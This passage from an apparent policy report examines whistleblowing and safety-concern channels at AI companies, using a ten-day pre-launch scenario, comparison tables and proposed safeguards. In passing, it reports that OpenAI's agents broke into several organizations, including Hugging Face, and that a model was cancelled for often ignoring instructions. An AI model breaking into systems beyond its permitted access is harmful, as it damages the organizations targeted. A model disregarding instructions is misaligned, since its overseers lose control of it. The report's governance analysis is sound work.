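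The letter also tested OpenAI's oversight bodies. The Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but none of its known powers lets it review a dismissal. The public replies came from the company and the unnamed research leader, and the committee did not announce any review of the matter. At the fifth decision point, then, the three employees seem to have depended on the management that dismissed them.

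### Jacob Coxon's resignation

An employee can also resign and speak afterwards. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives by racing to build more powerful models. According to NPR, the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision to leave.

Coxon got far more attention than most internal reports ever will. Lawmakers took notice, employees of other companies posted their own fears, and some AI executives called for ways to slow development. Within days, Altman promised evaluators wider access, and the White House accord followed before the end of the month. How much of this Coxon caused is unclear. OpenAI's agents had broken into several organizations over the summer, Anthropic had already promised evaluators more access, and politicians would probably have acted anyway.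 His resignation may have sped things up by giving people one person to associate with a complicated story.

His resignation does not show that Anthropic's internal channels failed him, because his warning was about the race between companies, including his former employer. Anthropic's published channel covers breaches of its own scaling policy, and a company can fully comply with such a policy while racing. OpenAI's broader definition of a safety concern would have let him report the race. But a compliance officer cannot settle whether a company should build its next model, and would probably have found that the people with the authority to decide had already chosen to take part in the race.

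Resigning suits that kind of disagreement, since Coxon could make his argument without using confidential information. In February 2026, a researcher had similarly left OpenAI over its plan for advertising in ChatGPT and explained her reasons in a newspaper essay. Resigning suits the evaluator much less. If she resigned on the first of the ten days, she would lose her unvested stock and her access to the logs, and the company could launch on schedule. Her confidentiality agreement would still bind her, so she might be able to tell the public only that she was worried.

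### Concerns that leave no public trace

In the same season, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. The Straits Times reported this in one sentence of a story about three dismissals. Somebody at the company must have found those faults and persuaded others that they mattered. Outsiders don't know who did this, whether they had to push, or whether the ordinary route through a manager was enough. If it was enough, the cancellation was the kind of success every channel is meant to produce.

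The public record is therefore a poor sample of how companies handle safety concerns. Suppose employees at each of two companies raise 100 concerns in a year. At the first, managers fix 90 of the problems, eight employees accept that they were wrong, and two go to the press. At the second, managers fix 20 problems, 78 employees give up, and two go to the press. Newspaper readers would see two employees' complaints about each company.

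Some of the missing cases would reflect badly on the companies. An employee who loses her job and signs a settlement may have to keep quiet about it. Journalists wouldn't report on an employee whose manager merely gives her duller work, and there is no record of an employee who never reported her concern.

This also makes it hard to compare companies. All three dismissal cases here come from OpenAI. OpenAI may treat critics worse than its rivals do, or its disputes may just be more likely to become public. Journalists follow it more closely than almost any other AI company, its employees post freely on social media, and in 2024 it released most former employees from their promises not to criticize it. A company that kept such promises in force would have fewer public disputes. The lack of a similar case at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI is weak evidence that their employees can speak up safely.

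Companies could fill part of the gap by regularly publishing figures on the use of each channel (AIWI's Level 2). The most informative figures would be how many safety concerns changed a release, and how many of the people who raised concerns still worked at the company two years later. A company with a few dozen cases a year could publish both numbers without identifying anyone.

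## Choosing, combining and testing channels

Every channel described so far protects an employee at some decision points and leaves her exposed at others. Whoever sets up channels for an AI company can't remove all these weaknesses, but can combine channels so that one protects her where another doesn't.

### The channels compared

The table describes each channel as companies or legislators usually set it up. The last column rates the evidence that the channel prevents harm or retaliation.

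| Channel | Speed | Protects identity | Can stop a release | Protects from retaliation | Who can disable it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or executive | Hours | No | Yes, if he agrees | No | The executive | Good evidence that his attitude matters |
| Anonymous hotline | Weeks | Partly | No | Little | Whoever controls the recipient list | Moderate, mostly on fraud and workplace complaints |
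| Ombudsperson | Same day | Yes, within limits | No | Little | Whoever sets his pay and term | Weak |
| Employee concerns program | Days to weeks | Partly | No | Some | Whoever controls its budget and access | Moderate, from nuclear power |
| Dissent procedure | Weeks | Rarely | Only if the decision has to wait | Little | Managers who can override it | Weak |
| Board-direct line | Days, or a whole quarter | Partly | Yes | Some | A majority of directors | Weak |
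| Report to a government body | Hours to send, months or years to resolve | Partly | Seldom | The most, but slowly | Legislators and courts | Moderate in finance, weak in safety |
| Public warning | Hours | Rarely | Only through pressure | Almost none in the US | The company, through its contracts | Anecdotes |

The main reasons for these ratings are:

- A receptive executive can fix a problem the same day, but he can also change his mind or leave.
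- A hotline can hide the reporter's name, but the facts in her report may still identify her.
- An ombudsperson can keep a secret because he doesn't investigate or decide anything.
- A concerns program can establish the facts, but somebody else has to act on them.
- A dissent procedure produces a written answer, often from someone who had already made up his mind.
- Directors can stop a launch if they hear about the problem in time.
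- A report to the government can bring legal protection, which mostly helps after the company has punished someone.
- A public warning reaches everybody at once and leaves the employee with few defenses.

The channels that best hide an employee's identity have no power over a release. Inside the company, usually only executives and directors can stop a release. A company therefore needs at least two channels and a rule that concerns pass from one to the other without anyone's permission.

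### Which deadlines fall before the launch

Suppose the evaluator finds the shortened test on a Monday (day 1), and the launch is due on Thursday of the following week (day 11). The table shows when she would hear back if she used each procedure on day 1.

| Procedure | Deadline or usual time | When that falls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's misconduct track | Acknowledgment in two business days, update in 30 days | Day 3, then day 31 |
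| Internal report under EU law | Acknowledgment in seven days, answer within three months | Day 8, then about day 90 |
| NRC non-concurrence | 11 to 15 business days | Days 16 to 22, but the document normally waits |
| NRC Differing Professional Opinion | 11 to 21 business days | Days 16 to 30, and nothing waits |
| Company hotline in North America | Median of 19 days to close a case | Day 20 |
| Anonymous channel under California's SB 53 | Monthly update, quarterly report to directors | Up to day 31, then up to about day 90 |

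Only the acknowledgments arrive before the launch. The hotline figure is for 2024 and comes from NAVEX (2025), which found medians of 56 days in the Asia-Pacific region and 69 in Europe.

The NRC made its deadlines much shorter in March 2026. Nuclear News reports that non-concurrences used to take 59 business days, and that two pilots of the new process averaged 7.5. A review of 7.5 business days would finish at about the time of the launch. The agency now ranks each issue by safety significance, checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and frees the assigned staff from other work. The two pilots suggest, though only weakly, that a formal review can fit into ten days if the reviewers have no other work.

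### Ten days with an executive who listens

On day 1, the evaluator tells her manager that the team ran 70 of 200 tasks, and he tells the executive that evening. On day 2, the executive asks the colleague who stopped the test why he stopped it. The colleague says another team had already done much of the same testing.

On day 3, a specialist from outside the launch team compares the two tests. She finds that the other team's work replaces most of the missing tasks, but nobody has done the specialists' phase. On day 4, the executive postpones the launch by a week so the specialists can have their two weeks and finish on day 17. He also corrects the launch summary.

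No formal channel could have done better, but this route depends on one person at every step. If the executive goes on leave on day 2, his deputy may know nothing about the concern. He might listen carefully and still accept a poor explanation, and nobody independent would check his judgment. If the chief executive overrules him on day 5, there may be no record that anyone raised the problem. A short written report to a second recipient on day 1 would take the evaluator an hour and protect her against all three problems.

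### Ten days with an executive who does not

Now suppose the executive tells the evaluator on day 1 that he will read her note after the launch. She files a hotline report that afternoon and gets an acknowledgment on day 3. The compliance officer handling it knows nothing about biology, so he asks the launch team for an expert opinion. The hotline route fails at this assessment stage, because the expert who answers on day 5 reports to the executive. The expert says that 70 tasks were plenty, and the officer closes the case.

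She sees the ombudsperson on day 2. With her permission, he asks the executive about the test without naming her. The executive replies that everyone at the launch meeting knows about it. The ombudsperson has no authority to do more.

The evaluator files a formal dissent on day 3. The executive's deputy chooses the reviewer, who asks for two weeks. The launch summary doesn't need the evaluator's signature, so the launch doesn't have to wait for his review.

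On day 4, she writes to a director. If the board has no procedure for such letters, he forwards hers to the chief executive, who tells him on day 8 that the matter is being handled. If the company has named a director to receive such letters and given him an adviser with access to the logs, he can still act, but he has a week left instead of ten days.

On day 5, she reports to the California Attorney General. An official may call the company before the launch, and the call alone might make its lawyers cautious. But SB 53 gives the state no power to halt a release. Any member of the public can also report safety incidents to the state, but that reporting system mostly covers harm that has already happened.

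By day 9, she can warn the public and risk her job, or stay silent. If the executive dismisses her on day 40, the courts can begin to help her, but by then the model will have been in use for a month.

She used up much of her time trying the channels one after another. She would have done better to write to the director on day 1, but an employee who has never used any of these channels can't be expected to know that, so the company has to choose the order for her in advance.

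### A minimum set for a frontier AI company

The hostile executive won because he controlled the expert, the reviewer and the launch. A company that builds the most capable models needs at least five things to take these out of his hands and protect the evaluator:

1. One address for safety concerns, outside the reporting line of anyone responsible for a release. It delivers each report to an employee concerns program and to the lawyer for the board's safety committee at the same time.
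2. An investigator with standing access to test plans, logs, the model and computing time.
3. A named director, and a substitute, who can hold a release.
4. An independent review before the company dismisses, demotes or cuts the pay of anyone who has raised a concern in the past two years.
5. Written permission for employees to give specified material to regulators and to a named outside evaluator.

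The evaluator should normally talk to her manager first, since he can often settle the matter in an hour. She should also write to the common address the same day, and the company's deadlines should run from then. This will turn some ordinary disagreements into formal cases, and some managers will feel accused. The company could instead give the manager one business day before she sends the report, which would keep more disputes informal but use up a tenth of the evaluator's time.

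The next step should not depend on anyone's opinion of her concern. In a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked when their policies protect employees who take a concern outside. Its list of possible answers included an imminent risk of serious harm, a report that implicates management or the board, and a missed deadline for an internal investigation. A company can use similar conditions inside, and send a concern to the named director automatically if any of these is true:

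- The release is less than 15 days away and the concern is still open.
- The report involves somebody responsible for the release.
- The employee has had no written answer within two business days.
- Somebody has refused the investigator access, or has proposed to dismiss or demote the employee.

Under these rules, an executive can't hold back a report by calling it minor. The evaluator's report would reach the director on day 1. The investigator could compare the plan with the logs on day 2, and the director could hear both sides and hold the release by day 4. The team would then finish the full test around day 18, and the launch would be about a week late.

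The director should be able to hold a release for up to three weeks, long enough to finish a test like this one. The safety committee could vote to lift the hold earlier, giving written reasons. The hold should also cover wide use of the model inside the company, because a dangerous model can do harm there too. Directors may find such decisions easier if they don't have to consider profit. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's restructuring, the company's agreements with two attorneys general oblige its directors to consider only its mission when they decide on safety and security.

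A company could give somebody else the power to pause a deployment. A chief safety officer understands the tests and can act within hours, but the chief executive can usually replace him. Requiring the evaluators' signatures would be just as fast, but executives would pressure the signers, and one stubborn evaluator could block a good model. An outside arbiter would be the most independent, but he would have to learn the company's tests in a few days and see dangerous material, and the company would have to pay him to be available. Pausing automatically for every formal dissent requires no decision by anyone, but is easier to abuse.

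### Reviewing decisions about the person who reported

Nuclear plants have long had advice on the fourth item in the set. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) describes such an environment as one where "employees feel free to raise safety concerns" to managers and the regulator without fear of retaliation. It suggests that senior managers review some dismissals and demotions beforehand, checking for the elements an employee would have to prove in a retaliation claim.

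The reviewers can also look for more ordinary warning signs, such as an action that departs from the company's normal practice or doesn't fit the employee's earlier performance reviews, or a supervisor who is in an unnecessary hurry. If the action is justified but would look like retaliation to the employee's colleagues, the company can delay it for further checks and then explain it to them as far as privacy allows.

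At an AI company, the senior manager who does the review might be the executive who wants the launch, so the review should go to the board committee's lawyer instead. This will sometimes protect an underperforming employee for a few extra weeks, which is a fairly small drawback.

### Making the set hard to cancel

An executive can quickly repeal an internal policy unless something prevents it. A large developer in California can make this harder by putting the deadlines and the director's power to hold a release in its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires to cover governance practices. Ignoring the deadlines or a director's hold then becomes a violation that employees can lawfully report.

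But because the law allows 30 days to publish a change, an executive could weaken the rules on day 2 and announce the change three weeks after the launch. The framework should state that changes to these rules need the safety committee's approval and take effect only after publication. Precise promises do create liability, which the company's lawyers may object to, but that liability also makes the promises harder for one executive to break.

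### Getting confidential material to a regulator or evaluator

OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. Most companies would accept this distinction, but it is hard to apply when the evidence for a concern is secret.

The law is clearest about reports to regulators. A confidentiality agreement cannot stop a covered employee from making a report that SB 53 protects, and the report is exempt from California's public records law. Before officials pass the report to other parts of government, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

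She should still send as little as possible. In the ten-day case, the first message needs only the number of planned and completed tasks, the date the team stopped, and the names of the documents that prove these facts. If officials need the tasks themselves, they can arrange a secure way to receive them or ask the company. The company can help by publishing a government contact and a secure transfer method in advance. An employee who is outside California, or is unsure whether she is a covered employee, should ask a lawyer before sending anything confidential.

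To send anything to a private evaluation organization, the employee needs the company's permission, and the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 show what can happen when the two sides disagree about whether she had it. A company can settle this with a standing agreement that it signs before any dispute arises. The agreement should:

- name the evaluator, and the employees who may talk to it
- list what they may share freely, such as task counts and test plans
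- name someone outside the launch team who approves anything else within one business day, in writing
- send every refusal to the named director
- let the evaluator contact the director and the regulator directly

The company keeps control of its most dangerous material, and the employee has a record that protects her. Under SB 53, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the company can do this before publishing its risk summary and need not delay for that reason.

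### What a small company can manage

Suppose an AI company has 30 employees and its founder controls the board. The company is probably too small for SB 53 to require it to run an anonymous channel, and the law may not apply to it at all. According to the NRC's guidance, informal practices may suit organizations with few employees and a simple management structure.

Anonymity is worth little in a company this small, because everybody knows who ran which test. The founder should spend the money on protecting people whose names he will learn anyway. The minimum would be:

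- an outside lawyer who receives concerns, and whose knowledge counts as notice to the company
- a technical reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, perhaps shared with other small companies
- one person outside management, such as an independent director, who can hold a release for a week
- a written promise that pay and vesting continue during any dispute about retaliation

A concern goes first to the founder, or to the lawyer if the founder is responsible for the release. If it is unanswered after one business day, it should go to the outside director. The same reviewer could examine the material, so it would not need to leave the company's systems. The company can copy the larger company's rules for reports to regulators.

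The founder can cancel these arrangements more easily than an executive at a large company could. An agreement with investors would make that harder, for example by requiring him to tell them within a day if he overrides a hold or dismisses the lawyer. Investors may want the launch even more than he does, but they would at least know what he had done. Relying on the founder's openness and writing nothing down is simpler, but it stops working when he is the one who is wrong.

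### Testing the machinery

The International Organization for Standardization's *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021) gives general guidance on running such a system, based on trust, impartiality and protection. It divides the work into receiving, assessing and addressing reports, and concluding cases. It defines wrongdoing as an act or omission that can cause harm, including a risk to public safety, so the shortened test would count as wrongdoing even if it broke no law. Separate clauses cover indicators, internal audits and management reviews.

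ISO 37002 is a useful checklist, but none of its four steps is a decision about whether to release a product, so a company could follow it closely and still launch before addressing a reported concern. PECB's *ISO 37002:2021 Whistleblowing management systems* explains that the standard is advice and uses "should" throughout its main clauses. The NRC's guidance is also voluntary. The agency based it on inspections of troubled plants, reviews of successful programs and talks with people in the industry, and warned that following it might not improve matters unless managers made further efforts.

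A company therefore has to test its own channels. The simplest test is a planted report, like those Soltes sent to company hotlines. Every quarter, the safety committee's lawyer could plant a discrepancy in a test summary and report it through the real form. She would then check whether both recipients got the report, how long they took to answer, and whether anyone tried to find out who had sent it. The report should not accuse a real person, and the lawyer should end the exercise before it affects a real launch.

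A timed drill tests the later steps. The company runs it without warning, preferably when the named director is traveling, and records how many hours it takes to reach him or his substitute. It also checks whether the investigator can open the logs without asking the launch team, and whether the engineers who control the release obey if the director orders a hold. If the drill takes 12 days, the channel is too slow for the ten-day case.

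Neither exercise shows whether the company handles real concerns honestly, so an outside expert should audit closed cases of every kind once a year, not only rejected dissents. The expert should read a random sample, every case closed on its first day, and every case that was still open when the company released a model.

### Checking what happens to people who report

A company can't tell how common retaliation is by counting substantiated complaints. JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures* cites NAVEX data in which companies substantiated 32 percent of retaliation reports in Europe and 17 percent in North America. Much of the difference probably comes from how companies investigate, since European employees are unlikely to be twice as good at recognizing retaliation.

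A better test compares the careers of people who reported concerns with those of similar colleagues. Suppose 20 employees at a company raised concerns under their own names, and five of them left within two years. Over the same period, 10 percent of 200 colleagues with the same kind of job, seniority and earlier performance ratings left. If those who reported had the same 10 percent chance of leaving, five or more of them would leave only about 4 percent of the time.

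That result should worry the board, but it would not prove retaliation, because people who raise concerns may already have been unhappy. The comparison should use ratings from before the report, since a manager may retaliate by lowering later ones. It should also cover bonuses, promotions and new stock grants. An outside firm can make the comparison without telling managers who is on the list, though the list will not include people who reported anonymously.

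The comparison also needs to cover a long enough period. According to AIWI, OpenAI checks for retaliation 30 to 45 days after it closes a case. This is a good practice and may catch a dismissal or a hostile manager, but many employees won't have had their next bonus or promotion decision by then.

### Why zero reports can mean safety or fear

Published totals let outsiders see whether employees use a channel, but they are easy to misread because companies with very different reporting rates can publish the same total. Suppose two AI companies each receive no deployment safety concerns in a year. Employees at the first notice an average of one serious problem a year and report 80 percent of them, while employees at the second notice an average of eight and report 10 percent.

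| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Problems employees notice per year | 1 | 8 |
| Share they report | 80% | 10% |
| Average reports per year | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a year with no reports | 45% | 45% |
| Average unreported problems per year | 0.2 | 7.2 |

If problems arise independently, the chance of a year without reports is e^−0.8, or 45 percent, at both companies. A year without reports therefore doesn't help tell the two companies apart, even though the second has 36 times as many hidden problems.

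Other figures can help tell them apart. At NAVEX's median rate, a company with 1,000 employees would receive 16 or 17 hotline reports a year on all subjects. If it receives none, even about expenses or rude managers, the hotline is probably broken, unknown to employees or distrusted by them. The usual rate may be somewhat lower, since NAVEX leaves out the least used hotlines.

The NRC's guidance suggests comparing the number of concerns employees take to the regulator with the number they raise internally. If the share of outside or anonymous reports rises, employees may have stopped trusting managers. The age of open cases shows whether the company is keeping up with the concerns raised. The NRC adds that no single indicator is enough to judge a workplace, and that none has a fixed level that marks an unhealthy one.

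A company can use an anonymous survey to ask staff directly about the missing reports. The questions should cover whether employees noticed a serious problem in the past year, whether they reported it and, if not, why. An independent organization should run the survey, and the company should tell staff the results. Exit interviews can pick up concerns that employees were afraid to raise while they worked there.

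*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos 2026) reports a survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent fear of losing equity. A marketing agency ran the survey and it is unclear how it found its respondents, so the 82 percent figure may be far too high. But AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. A company can find out at little expense whether this is true of its own staff.

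### False reports, fairness and overload

An employee can misuse any channel strong enough to stop a launch. She might report a rival team to delay its model, or file a concern because she expects to lose her job and wants protection. The standard in ISO 37002 is that she reasonably believes the report is true when she makes it, as someone else in her position would. That covers honest mistakes but not fabrications. A company should punish an employee only for a report she knew was false, and someone outside the launch team should decide whether she knew.

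A selfish motive doesn't make a report wrong, and it matters little when the logs can settle the question.

Protection should not excuse poor work either. Under ISO 37002, action over an employee's own misconduct or performance does not count as harmful if it is unrelated to her report, and SB 53 lets a company discipline someone for unrelated conduct even while a court order protects her. But a reviewer should be suspicious if the records of her poor work begin right after her report.

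The colleague who stopped the test also needs protection, and ISO 37002 has a clause on protecting people who are the subject of a report. He should learn what the allegation is and have a chance to answer it before anyone reaches a conclusion, but he doesn't need to know who made it. If he had a good reason for stopping the test, everyone who heard the allegation should hear that too.

The company can make this easier by separating the safety question from the question of blame. A documented gap in a test is enough to delay a release for a few days, even if nobody yet knows why the gap exists. Disciplining the colleague requires much stronger evidence and can wait until after the launch.

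Urgent reports could also be missed if too many come in. That seems unlikely, since NRC employees formally dispute about ten decisions a year or fewer, according to Nuclear News, but an AI company that makes reporting easier may get more. Someone should sort new reports on the day they arrive by how severe the harm could be, how soon the release is, and whether the company could undo it. If reports still pile up, the named director needs to know, before he lets the next release go ahead, how many concerns about it are unread.
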